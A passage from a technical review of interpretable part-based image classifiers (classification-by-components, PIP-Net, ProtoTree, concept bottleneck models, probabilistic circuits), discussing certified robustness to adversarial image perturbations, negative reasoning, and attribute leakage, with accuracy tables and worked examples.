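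The revised network also includes an older method as a special case. If each plan requires a single component and ignores the rest, and all temperatures are equal, the network predicts the class with the nearest component. This is the rule of generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), which dates from 1996.

Saralajew and colleagues use the link to RBF networks to explain why part-based classifiers are often good at recognizing images that belong to none of their classes. They cite a proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) that an RBF network with softmax gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from every center, because all the similarities and class scores approach 0. The proof does not carry over directly to the revised network. When an input is far from every component, each class probability approaches its constant $\beta_c$, so one class still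 gets a higher probability than the others, as it did with the blank image.

### Digits without a backbone

To test the rule by itself, Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers directly on MNIST pixels. The component-based networks and the RBF network each had 20 learned images, and GLVQ had two prototypes per digit. In both versions of classification-by-components, each digit had two plans, and only the better match counted. The table gives the average percent accuracy over five runs. The columns differ in how the networks measure distance.

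| Model | Euclidean, squared | Euclidean | Tangent, squared | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 79.5 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| Original classification-by-components | 81.8 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Revised classification-by-components | 87.4 | 77.6 | 95.9 | 92.5 |
| Plain RBF network | 92.2 | 85.2 | 97.8 | 96.5 |

With squared Euclidean distances, the revision makes about 31% fewer errors than the original. Its results also vary less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points compared with 2.0. Because the two rules can express the same functions, these results support the claim that the new parameters are easier to train. The revised network learned separate plans for different ways of writing a 5, which the original did not, but it still learned some components more than once.

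The tangent distance makes each component more flexible. A component becomes an image plus 12 directions in which it may vary, for example by tilting slightly, and the network measures the distance to the best-fitting variation. This raises the revised network's accuracy to 95.9% and the original's to 95.0%, and without squaring the two are equally accurate. The tangent distance therefore improves accuracy far more than the revised rule does, and with components this flexible, the original's flaw hardly affects accuracy. The tangent distance also makes a component harder to inspect, because each one now contains as many numbers as 13 images.

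A plain RBF network is more accurate in every column. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the difference, 4.8 points in the first column, to the interpretability constraints. But the RBF network also trained with a different loss, so the constraints may not explain the whole difference. All these accuracies are low for MNIST, where the 2019 network with a small backbone and full-size components reached 99.3%.

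Saralajew and colleagues also built a version without a backbone, whose components are patches of 7 by 7 pixels with max pooling over their positions. Training produced two plans for the digit 7, one for the American way of writing it and one for the European way, although nobody had labeled the styles. The American plan requires the corner at the upper right and the absence of two round shapes, which helps rule out a 9. The European plan has components for the crossbar, a line ending on the left and an upside-down T, and curves count as evidence against the class. A reader can follow both plans from the pictures of the patches. These patches are much closer to Biederman's idea of generic parts than the full-size components were, at least for this digit.

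### How far can an image change before the class does?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes a classifier choose the wrong class. For the revised network without a backbone, Saralajew and colleagues prove that every correctly classified image has a safe radius. No change smaller than this radius can alter the predicted class, whatever method an attacker uses. The theorem assumes that

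- each detection probability is an exponential of the distance, $e^{-d/\sigma}$;
- the size of the change is measured with the same kind of distance as the one between images and components.

The proof starts from the triangle inequality. If an image moves by a distance $\varepsilon$, its distance from any component changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so each detection probability shrinks or grows by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/\sigma}$. The proof then assumes the worst. All the evidence for the correct class $y$ shrinks by this factor, and all the evidence against it grows by the same factor. With $u=e^{\varepsilon/\sigma}$, the lead over another class $c'$ is at least

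$$\frac{C}{u}-Au+B,$$

where

$$C=\sum_k\big[b_{y,k}r_{y,k}+b_{c',k}(1-r_{c',k})\big]d_k,$$
$$A=\sum_k\big[b_{y,k}(1-r_{y,k})+b_{c',k}r_{c',k}\big]d_k,\qquad B=\beta_y-\beta_{c'}.$$

(Saralajew and colleagues include the minus sign in $A$.) The safe radius is the $\varepsilon$ at which this expression reaches 0. If there are several wrong classes, the safe radius is the smallest of their individual radii. If the components have different temperatures, the smallest temperature replaces $\sigma$.

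For the example image, with "1" as the correct class and "8" as its rival, $C$ is 0.52, $A$ is 0.22 and $B$ is 0.37. The lead starts at 0.68 and the lower limit reaches 0 at $u=2.62$, which gives a safe radius of $0.96\,\sigma$.

The guarantee is very cautious for two reasons. At $u=2.62$, the proof allows for the bar's detection probability to grow from 0.9 to 2.4, although a probability can't exceed 1. It also allows for the same detection to shrink where that hurts the "1" and grow where that helps the "8", but no real image can do both. The true safe radius is therefore probably much larger.

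Squared distances weaken the guarantee further. Moving the image by a given amount changes a squared distance more when the component is far away, so the theorem has to account for the farthest component, even if it has little effect on the decision. With the tangent distance, the nearest variation of a component can also shift when the image moves, which halves the guaranteed radius.

Saralajew and colleagues tested the guarantee on MNIST with changes of length 1, such as turning one black pixel white or altering all 784 pixels by about 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly with a safe radius of at least 1. They also measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. An image that the network still classifies correctly under these attacks may be misclassified under a better one, so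 the accuracy under a perfect attack lies between the two figures. The table covers the squared distances.

| Model | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| Revised | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| Revised, trained for robustness | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| GLVQ with tangent distance | 94.1 | 81.4 | 63.7 |
| Revised with tangent distance, trained for robustness | 91.9 | 70.8 | 1.6 |

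The networks trained for robustness use the safe radius as their training loss. This raises certified accuracy from 0.2% to 15.2% but lowers accuracy under attack from 68.1% to 62.8%. Training seems to have made the images easier to certify but no more resistant to attack.

GLVQ has a simpler guarantee that involves only the nearest prototype of the correct class and the nearest prototype of any other class. Its safe radius is half the difference between their distances from the image. Saralajew and colleagues blame the lower figure for their network on the repeated use of the triangle inequality, and their results without squaring support this. In those results, the version trained for robustness certifies 35.0% of the images, and GLVQ certifies 32.4%. If all components also share one temperature, the revised network certifies 36.0% without special training. Still, GLVQ with the tangent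 distance certifies 63.7% and is more accurate than any robustness-trained network in the table, so someone who mainly wanted a guarantee would choose it over the revision.

Saralajew and colleagues say that certified accuracy cannot be calculated for the original network. But a trained original network can be rewritten as a revised one with the same outputs, so the theorem should also apply to the original if its detection probabilities are exponentials.

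Even networks not trained for robustness did well under attack, and Saralajew and colleagues tested two possible reasons. One was that robust networks have clear-cut plans, but some robust networks did not. The other was that a larger lead makes a network more robust. To test this, the researchers trained 1,000 models that all solved a simple artificial problem perfectly and ranked them by average lead and by robustness. The rankings did not match, and the researchers consider the cause of the robustness an open question.

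### From features back to pixels

When the classifier uses a backbone, the safe radius applies to the feature vectors, not to the photograph. Two photographs that look the same to a person can have very different features, so a tiny change in pixels may move the features by more than even a large safe radius.

*Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, 2026) proves that a guarantee in feature space carries over to pixels if the backbone is Lipschitz continuous. This means that moving the input by some distance moves the features by at most a constant $L$ times that distance. A safe radius of $\varepsilon$ in feature space then guarantees a safe radius of $\varepsilon/L$ in pixels. If $L$ is 10, a radius of 1 shrinks to 0.1. For an ordinary deep network, $L$ may be so large that the pixel radius is too small to be useful.

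Khalid and Paaßen tried to keep $L$ at 1 during training by adding random noise to each image and penalizing the backbone if the features moved farther than the pixels. They used GLVQ on top of a small backbone rather than classification-by-components. On MNIST and two collections of small photographs, this network withstood attacks better than the same network trained without the penalty, and better than networks with ordinary classification heads, whether or not those were trained with the penalty. However, the penalty is computed only on random changes, while an attacker looks for the worst one, so the trained backbone may not meet the theorem's condition. The attacks were also simple. Khalid and Paaßen call the robustness unsatisfactory because, on the photographs, changes that a person would ignore still altered the predicted class.

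The deep networks in the 2025 paper have no guarantee, even in feature space, because they use PIP-Net's softmax scores as detection probabilities and the theorems require exponentials.

### Merging components and partial interpretability

Saralajew and colleagues published the revision in April 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They list several weaknesses that the new formula does not remove. Training the deep version can be sensitive to the starting values and to how the backbone was pretrained. In large networks without a backbone, components often converged to the same point, especially with the robustness loss, and some classes used only one of their plans. When components are identical, their priors can be divided arbitrarily, like the weights of the beak and the eye stripe in the earlier example, so the priors lose the definite meaning the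 revision was supposed to give them.

Saralajew and colleagues leave a method for keeping components apart to future work. Their network trains with a single loss term and needs no penalties to separate the components or tie them to training images, which they present as an advantage. However, the deep version starts with PIP-Net's pretraining, which has its own loss terms.

The fixed axes in Carretero and colleagues' OPAL cannot merge, but each belongs to only one class, so OPAL lacks the shared parts that classification-by-components was designed to use. Carretero and colleagues compare the training requirements of eight earlier interpretable models, from ProtoPNet to LucidPPN, but leave out both versions of classification-by-components.

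Saralajew and colleagues claim full interpretability only for the networks without a backbone, and they warn that even these become hard to read if they grow too large. They call the deep version only partially interpretable. They cannot explain why one of its components has a larger weight than another, and when a patch contains both bird and background, they often can't tell which the network used. When they compared the evidence for fish crow and common raven in a photograph of a fish crow, the largest single contribution came from a component they could not interpret, and it supported the raven. The network still chose the crow because several smaller contributions outweighed it. They add that interpreting the components takes expert knowledge, that users may read their own expectations into the pictures, and that the field lacks quantitative ways to check such interpretations.

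## Can the absence of a part count as evidence?

In classification-by-components, failing to find a loop makes the classifier more likely to label an image a "1". Most other part-based classifiers base their scores on the parts they find. Saralajew and colleagues point out in the 2025 revision that researchers use "negative reasoning" to mean two different things. In ProtoPNet, it means that a detected part lowers a class's score, while in classification-by-components it means that a missing part raises the score.

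### A constant for each class

Suppose that the detection scores $d_k$ lie between 0 and 1, and that class $c$ has a weight $a_{c,k}\ge 0$ for positive evidence and a weight $n_{c,k}\ge 0$ for negative evidence. If detected parts count against the class, its score is

$$v_c=\sum_k a_{c,k}\,d_k-\sum_k n_{c,k}\,d_k.$$

If missing parts count in its favor instead, the score is

$$u_c=\sum_k a_{c,k}\,d_k+\sum_k n_{c,k}\,(1-d_k)=v_c+\sum_k n_{c,k}.$$

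The difference is the class's total negative weight, which is the same for every photograph. If a loop appears in the image, both scores fall by the same amount. If all classes have the same total negative weight, both rules rank the classes in the same order and softmax gives the same probabilities. Otherwise, the difference favors classes with more negative weight and can change which class scores highest.

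In the digit example, the constant is 0.47 for the "1" and 0.10 for the "8". If a smudged image has detection probabilities of 0.2 for the bar and 0.3 for the loop, the "1" scores 0.44 and the "8" scores 0.34, so the classifier chooses "1". Removing the constants lowers the scores to −0.03 and 0.24, and the classifier chooses "8" instead.

ProtoPNet's final layer starts with a weight of −0.5 between each species and the 1,990 prototypes of other species. These weights have the same total for every species, so rewarding a bird for lacking other species' parts, instead of penalizing it for having them, would add the same constant to every species' score and leave every prediction unchanged. After the refit, the totals can differ, and so can the constants. The final layer has no bias (a learned constant for each class), so it cannot make up the difference.

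Many ordinary networks do have a bias there. A class with a bias of 5 and a weight of −1 for some feature scores highest when that feature is missing. This suggests that absence can count as evidence in such networks, although Saralajew and colleagues wrote in 2019 that ReLU, a function that sets negative activations to 0, forces them to use only positive reasoning.

### Would a person reason this way?

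Chen and colleagues penalize ProtoPNet's cross-class weights because they want the model to rely less on ruling out one species to choose another. They describe ruling out a species as finding a patch that is *not* typical of it. That describes a missing match, but their formula subtracts points for matches that the network finds. Saralajew and colleagues attribute to Chen and colleagues the view that people don't find negative reasoning intuitive. Nauta and colleagues forbid negative weights altogether, and *Personalized Interpretability*, which builds on PIP-Net, keeps this restriction. Nauta and colleagues appeal to Biederman's recognition-by-components, but the same theory inspired classification-by-components, so the theory alone doesn't settle whether absence should count as evidence.

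The images in some classes share only the absence of certain parts. In Nauta and colleagues' clip-art example, the children are sad when the picture contains neither a sun nor a dog. With one part for the sun, one for the dog and no negative weights, both classes score 0 on a sad picture. PIP-Net could solve this with a part that is always present, such as a child's face. If the face gives "sad" 5 points and the sun and the dog each give "happy" 10, the network classifies every picture correctly. But its scoring sheet would then list the face as the reason for "sad", although the class depends on the sun and dog being absent.

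Saralajew and colleagues defend negative reasoning by citing a 2017 cognitive science paper by Hsu and colleagues on rational inferences from absent data. Probability theory also supports such inferences, but their strength depends on how often the part is visible when the bird has it. Suppose a cardinal's broad beak is visible in 90% of cardinal photographs and no flycatcher has one. If the detector is perfect, not finding the beak shifts the odds toward the flycatcher by a factor of 10. If the beak were visible in only 20% of cardinal photographs, the factor would be 1.25. Training can give a rarely visible part a small weight, but the weight is the same for every photograph. In a particular photograph, the network can't distinguish a beak that the bird lacks from one that a leaf covers.

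The main example in the 2025 paper is a vermilion flycatcher, which resembles a cardinal. PIP-Net compares patches with similar colors or color contrasts. The revised classification-by-components network uses two pieces of evidence for the flycatcher that a birdwatcher might well cite: the presence of a pointed, streamlined beak and the absence of the cardinal's broad beak.

However, the example doesn't show that the network needs to use the beak's absence as evidence. A positive-only head could also raise the cardinal's score for a broad beak, and the cardinal would not get that increase here. The two reasons may not be independent either. The deep network uses PIP-Net's softmax scores, so a high score for the pointed beak forces a low score for the broad beak in the same patch, and the network partly counts the same observation twice.

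Saralajew and colleagues also show an image of a cardinal that gets credit for having no water in the background. They regard this as useful context, since cardinals in CUB often appear away from the coast. But a cardinal photographed beside a pond would lose this credit even if the bird looked the same.

Missing parts are also harder to show to a reader. A network can draw a box around a beak it has found, but it has nowhere to draw one for a beak it has not found. *Personalized Interpretability* shows PIP-Net parts that mix throats and heads of different colors. The box around a detected part shows which of these the network found, but if the part is missing, the reader has to know everything it covers to understand what the photograph lacks.

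### Accuracy without negative evidence

Saralajew and colleagues trained a positive-only version of their deep network to test whether negative reasoning improves accuracy. They built this version from PIP-Net, using softmax to make each class's weights add up to 1. The table gives percent accuracy for networks with a ConvNeXt backbone.

| Network | Weights | Missing parts count | CUB | CARS | PETS |
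|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised classification-by-components | add up to 1 | yes | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Positive-only version | add up to 1 | no | 28.6 | 25.3 | 69.5 |
| PIP-Net | unlimited | no | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 |

Saralajew and colleagues attribute their network's advantage over PIP-Net to negative reasoning. But PIP-Net reaches 84.3% on CUB without negative reasoning, while the positive-only version of their network reaches only 28.6%. Unlike PIP-Net, that version limits its weights, so the lack of negative evidence can't be the only cause of the drop. The table also doesn't include a network with unlimited weights that counts missing parts as evidence, so it can't show whether negative evidence helps in general or mainly makes up for the limit.

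Unlimited weights make negative ones less necessary, because adding the same amount to every class's weight for a part raises all the scores equally and doesn't change the winner. A network can therefore count a loop in favor of the other nine digits instead of against the "1". This makes the scoring sheet longer, since nine positive weights replace one negative weight.

A thought experiment by Saralajew and colleagues helps show why limited weights are different. Suppose classes A and B share several features, and A has one more. Because B has fewer features, losing one affects B more if only detected features count and all count equally. Saralajew and colleagues point out that counting the absence of A's extra feature as evidence for B restores the balance.

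With four shared features, the problem is worse than an imbalance. The first two heads in the table give equal weight to all features that count for a class. The third gives each shared feature a weight of 0.8 for A and 1 for B, and gives the extra feature a weight of 1 for A.

| Head | Photo of A: score of A | Photo of A: score of B | Photo of B: score of A | Photo of B: score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
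| Positive only, weights add up to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Missing feature counts for B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Positive only, unlimited weights | 4.2 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |

A photo of A contains everything that B requires, so B also gets a perfect score under the first head. That head could avoid the tie by assigning some of B's weight to a feature that neither class has, but it would have to learn to do this during training. Bird species share many features, so the problem could be common in CUB.

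The training loss may have made matters worse. If the positive-only network kept PIP-Net's training formula, no class total could exceed 1. With 200 species, even a perfect answer would then give the correct one a training probability of only 1%, and would lower the classification penalty only from 5.3, the value for a blind guess, to 4.6.

The experiments on MNIST without a backbone also suggest that the loss matters. Accuracy falls from 87.4% to 77.3% when Saralajew and colleagues restrict the network to positive reasoning. But they trained the full network with the margin loss and the positive-only one with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. They also trained both networks with the robustness loss, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives percent accuracy with squared distances.

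| Distance | Training loss | With negative reasoning | Positive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Different for each | 87.4 | 77.3 |
| Euclidean | Robustness loss for both | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Tangent | Different for each | 95.9 | 92.1 |
| Tangent | Robustness loss for both | 91.9 | 91.5 |

When both networks are trained with the same loss, the Euclidean gap shrinks from 10.1 points to 2.0, almost entirely because the positive-only network improves. Across all eight comparisons with the robustness loss, including those without squaring and those with a shared temperature, negative reasoning changes accuracy by −0.3 to +2.0 points. When the networks are trained with different losses, it appears to add 2.3 to 12.5 points.

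The positive-only network's weak results may come largely from the form of the robustness loss, which suits its limited scores badly. For this network, the loss depends on the ratio between the correct class's score and its rival's, so a lead of 0.2 to 0.1 counts as much as one of 0.8 to 0.4. Cross-entropy normally applies softmax, which depends on the differences between scores. If all ten scores lie between 0 and 1, softmax can't give the correct digit a probability above about 23%.

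The deep network gives another reason for doubt. With a ResNet50 backbone and 2,000 components, it reaches 83.3% on CUB, even though Saralajew and colleagues observe that it "rarely uses negative reasoning". They consider its predictions less reliable than those of the ConvNeXt version, which is 4.5 points more accurate. But PIP-Net, which has no negative reasoning, gains 2.3 points from switching to ConvNeXt, so the backbone probably accounts for part of the difference. Negative evidence may well help a network with limited weights, but these experiments don't show that it explains most of the 59-point gap on CUB.

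### An image with nothing to detect

If the network detects none of its parts, as in a blank image, a positive-only head gives every class a score of 0. In classification-by-components, each class gets its constant instead, such as 0.47 for the "1". A perfect "1" scores 0.95, so a threshold between 0.47 and 0.95 would reject the blank image. But the more a class relies on missing parts, the closer the blank image's score gets to that of a perfect example. If 90% of a class's weight were negative, a blank image would score 0.9.

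The 2019 ImageNet network comes close to this situation. An average class had negative weights above 0.75 for more than half of the components and positive weights that large for only about five. If the network detected nothing, such a class would score at least 0.46, regardless of its remaining weights. A simple remedy would be to report positive and negative evidence separately and abstain when the positive evidence is close to 0.

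Positive-only heads are also better suited to images with several objects. If a photograph shows a "1" beside an "8", with both the bar and the loop fully detected, the "8" scores 0.90 but the "1" only 0.53, because the loop counts against the "1". PIP-Net has no such penalty. *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) shows examples in which the network recognizes both animals in PETS photographs with a second animal pasted in, although it was trained on photographs of single animals.

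Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing that an input belongs to none of the known classes. Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net for this by keeping scores of 0 at 0. They rejected batch normalization, a common way of rescaling a network's numbers, because it can change the 0 of a missing part to another value. Dividing the list of scores by its Euclidean length keeps the zeros but can inflate tiny scores. For example, scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0 would become 0.45, 0.89 and 0. PIP-Net also ignores detection scores below 0.1 when it classifies a new photograph. Without this cutoff, five parts with scores of 0.09 and weights of 14 would add 6.3 points to a class's score.

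The softmax within each patch complicates this design, because a patch's scores add up to 1 even if the patch resembles nothing the network has learned. To abstain, the network has to spread the scores thinly or assign the patch to parts that no class uses. All the classes together use only about 172 of the 768 parts in the PETS network, and about 495 in the CUB network. Nauta and colleagues consider their results consistent with earlier findings that sparse weights help to detect unfamiliar images.

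To measure this ability, they set a threshold for each class so that the network accepted 95% of photographs from its own collection. They then gave it photographs from the other two collections and counted how many it wrongly accepted.

| Trained on | PETS accepted | CUB accepted | CARS accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| CUB | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| CARS | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

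The network rejects most unfamiliar photographs, but telling cars from birds is an easy test. A bird species missing from the training data would be harder to reject, because it shares many parts with known species. In the supplement's examples, PIP-Net trained on PETS gives pictures without animals a score of 0, but a water buffalo gets low scores above 0 because it somewhat resembles a black dog. The table also has no results for a ConvNeXt with an ordinary head, so it doesn't show how much PIP-Net's design contributes to the success. The network needs a separate threshold for each class because its weights have no upper limit.

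Saralajew and colleagues attribute such results to the relation to RBF networks, but they acknowledge that PIP-Net does well even though it doesn't measure similarity the way an RBF network does. Their explanation therefore can't account for PIP-Net, which is the best-documented case. The explanation also holds only if the backbone places unfamiliar photographs far from all centers, which its training doesn't guarantee.

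## Can parts be combined by rules instead of sums?

If a class requires three equally weighted parts and the network detects them at 1, 1 and 0, their average score is 0.67, even though one part is missing. A logical AND, which multiplies the scores, gives 0. Multiplying scores ranks classes in the same order as adding the scores' logarithms, and the logarithm of a score near 0 is a very large negative number, so one missing part can outweigh all the detected ones. This strictness can also penalize the correct class. If the network detects ten required parts of a bird at 0.9 each, the average is 0.9 but the product is 0.35, and a leaf in front of the beak can rule out the correct species.

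A weighted sum with a bias can imitate a single AND. If each of three parts adds 1 point and the class starts at −2.5, its total is positive only when the network finds all three. Alternatives are harder. Imagine that species A has either a red chest and black wings or a yellow chest and green wings, and that species B has the other two combinations. Let $r$ be 1 for a red chest and 0 for a yellow one, and let $b$ be 1 for black wings and 0 for green ones. Under any weighted sum, A's lead over B has the form $L(r,b)=\alpha+\beta r+\gamma b$, so

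$$L(1,1)+L(0,0)=L(1,0)+L(0,1).$$

The left side has to be positive because both of its birds belong to A, and the right side has to be negative because both of its birds belong to B, so no weights can work. Classification-by-components avoids the problem if each class has two plans and only the better match counts. Other designs run a sequence of tests on the parts or apply logical rules to them.

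### One question at a time

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, a decision tree with one prototype at each node. The network measures the distance $d$ between the prototype and the closest latent patch, then sends the image right ("present") with probability $e^{-d}$ and left ("absent") with probability $1 - e^{-d}$. Every image follows both branches at every node, weighted by these probabilities, because gradient descent can't handle all-or-nothing choices.

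The probability of reaching a leaf, the end of a path, is the product of the probabilities along the path, so each leaf stands for an AND of present and absent parts. Each leaf also holds a learned probability for every class. To make a prediction, the model averages these class probabilities over all leaves, weighting each leaf by the probability of reaching it.

In a hypothetical two-level tree, the top node checks for a red chest, the right node for a black wing, and the left node for a black stripe near the eye. If the distances are 0.105, 0.223 and 1.20, the parts are present with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

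| Leaf | Probability of reaching it | Scarlet tanager | Summer tanager | Waxwing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest, black wing | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Red chest, no black wing | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| No red chest, eye stripe | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No red chest, no eye stripe | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prediction | | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

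If a twig hides the wing and the wing's probability drops to 0.1, the prediction changes to 0.80 for the summer tanager and 0.14 for the scarlet tanager. The red chest is as clear as before, but it can't compensate for the hidden wing.

Nauta and colleagues got worse results when they trained the leaves the same way as the prototypes, so they update the leaves separately. Each training photograph counts toward its own species in every leaf, in proportion to how much that leaf contributed to the species' predicted probability. If the example photograph shows a scarlet tanager, 97% of its count goes to the first leaf, which contributed 0.684 of the 0.707 predicted probability.

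The routing rule also partly replaces ProtoPNet's extra penalties. An image goes right with a probability of 0.99 only if one of its patches is within 0.01 of the prototype, so confident predictions require prototypes that are very close to real patches. Nauta and colleagues find that projecting the prototypes once, after training, is enough. They also remove leaves that give all classes nearly the same probability, along with any prototypes that no longer lead to a remaining leaf.

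The pruned tree for CUB has about 200 prototypes, and a photograph passes about eight of them on its way to a leaf. This is close to the minimum, because a tree of yes-or-no questions that gives each of 200 equally common species its own leaf needs at least $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ questions on average.

Following the more probable branch at every node gives a single path through the tree. In one example, the bird has a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye, and the tree classifies it as a scarlet tanager. In the soft tree, this path only summarizes the computation. If each of eight decisions has probability 0.9, the path has probability 0.43, so more than half of the weight lies on other leaves. Nauta and colleagues report that a trained tree can use hard decisions without losing accuracy. With hard decisions, the path is the whole computation from the detections to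 the class.

A reader can print the whole tree, trace any photograph through it and find the node where a misclassified image followed the wrong branch. As in other part-based networks, the reader still can't tell why a patch matched a prototype, and it is hard to show that a part is missing.

### Attributes that a person can correct

ProtoTree's questions are pictures that a reader has to put into words, while concept bottleneck models use named attributes from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained such a model on CUB with 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing color and beak shape. A single linear layer turns the predicted attributes into a species, so the decision is again based on a weighted sum, with each weight attached to a named attribute.

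Because the attributes have names, a person can correct their values. In a version that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, a radiologist may see that a supposed bone spur is an artifact, change that one value and see how the grade changes. The program stores each attribute as a logit $z$, which corresponds to the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Complete certainty would require an infinite logit, so a correction to "yes" sets $z$ to the 95th percentile of the attribute's usual values, and a correction to "no" sets it to the 5th (*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025).

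Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some of the model's wrong attributes with the true ones, which made the model considerably more accurate than an ordinary network. The effect of a correction shows how the model's prediction depends on its attributes, which may differ from how cause and effect work in the world. In their example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can still make the predicted grade more accurate, although reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

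Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model. The independent version trains the head on the true attribute labels. The sequential version trains the attribute network first, then the head on its predictions. The joint version trains both stages together on a weighted sum of the species penalty and the attribute penalties. The table gives error rates on CUB. For the ordinary network, they fitted a linear readout afterwards to see how well its internal features predict the attributes.

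| Training | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

An attribute error of 3.4% sounds small, but it means almost four wrong attributes per photograph.

The labels also affect what an attribute score measures. Koh and colleagues considered the original labels too noisy and replaced them with the majority label for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled "black wings", including one whose wings are out of view. The network can then predict "black wings" correctly by recognizing a crow from its head, so a high score may mean only that the bird resembles a species with black wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc explanation methods to trained models and found that the concepts did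 not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Rudin argues that post-hoc methods can mislead, but this result is unsurprising given the majority labels.

### Information that the names do not express

The attributes are in principle the only route from the photograph to the class, but their scores can carry more information than the attributes' names suggest, a problem called leakage. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes leakage as undesired information passing through the bottleneck and cites evidence for it from Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), and Makonnen and colleagues (2025).

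Suppose two species have the same label for every attribute, including black wings. The network may still produce a "black wings" logit of 4 for one species and 6 for the other. The corresponding probabilities are 0.982 and 0.998, so the network correctly predicts black wings for both. But a head that compares the logit with 5 can separate the species, and an explanation would then cite "black wings" as the reason for choosing between two birds that both have them.

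Joint training barely penalizes this leak. The attribute penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.018 for the first species and 0.002 for the second. Koh and colleagues multiply attribute penalties by 0.01 in their joint model for CUB, so the difference adds only 0.00016 to the total loss. Attribute accuracy would not reveal the leak, even if it were perfect.

Leakage also undermines corrections. Suppose a person looks at an image of the first species and correctly confirms that its wings are black. The program then sets the logit for black wings to its 95th percentile, say 6. The head now predicts the second species, although its prediction was right before the correction.

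The error rates on CUB are consistent with leakage but do not establish it. Joint training lowers the species error by about four points, while the number of wrong attributes per photograph only falls from about 3.8 to 3.5. The gain could come from the better attributes, from extra information in the scores, or from both. The sequential head also learns from predicted scores, so it could have used extra information in them, but it does no better than the independent head. Soft scores alone therefore seem to have added little usable information, and any leak more likely comes from training the scores jointly with the head.

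A simple countermeasure is to round each attribute probability to yes or no before the next stage uses it. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, do this in their own network and in the concept bottleneck model they compare it with. Rounding removes the difference between 0.982 and 0.998, but it also removes the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, so the head no longer receives information about which attributes were doubtful. Training could still turn an unimportant attribute into a signal for the class, but the attribute would then be wrong on some photographs, which a comparison with the labels could reveal.

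### Adding up every combination of attributes

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind ProtoPNet, replace the linear head with a calculation over all combinations of attributes in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*. Their attributes have several possible values. A traffic sign has a color, a shape, a symbol and a text, and the first network outputs a probability for each value of each. If $a=(a_1,\dots,a_K)$ is one combination of values, the probability of class $y$ for image $x$ is

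$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a}P(y\mid a)\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(a_k\mid x).$$

The product is the probability that the image shows this combination, and $P(y\mid a)$ is the probability that something with this combination belongs to the class.

This head can tell species A from species B even if a few birds of species A have a red chest and green wings. As an invented example, suppose the first network gives the chest a 0.9 probability of being red and the wings a 0.8 probability of being black.

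| Chest, wings | Frequency in A | Frequency in B | $P(A\mid a)$ | Probability from the image | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, black | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Red, green | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Yellow, black | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Yellow, green | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | | 1 | 0.78 |

The head gives species A a probability of 0.78 and species B the remaining 0.22. Chen and colleagues call the combination that contributes most the "most probable explanation". Here it is the red chest with black wings, which contributes 0.72 of the 0.78.

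The frequencies are stored in a probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that represents the joint probability of the attributes and the class. In the simplest version, a person writes the rules. Each rule, such as "if circle, red and slash, then no entry", is a product that equals 1 if all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and a final sum weights the rules by how often they occur in the training data. Dividing two outputs of the circuit gives $P(y\mid a)$. If no rule covers a combination, both outputs are 0 and the division is undefined, so the program must handle that case separately. In Chen and colleagues' method, an algorithm can also learn a larger circuit from the data.

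The calculation is exact if the attributes contain everything in the image that matters for the class and are independent of each other once the image is known. The independence assumption can fail badly when a photograph is unclear, though Chen and colleagues describe both assumptions as mild. Suppose a distant bird is either red with black wings or yellow with green wings, with equal odds. Either way, it belongs to species A. The first network can only output 0.5 for each color, so the formula assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations and gives A a probability of 0.55. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have linked the independence assumption to limited expressiveness and spurious correlations.

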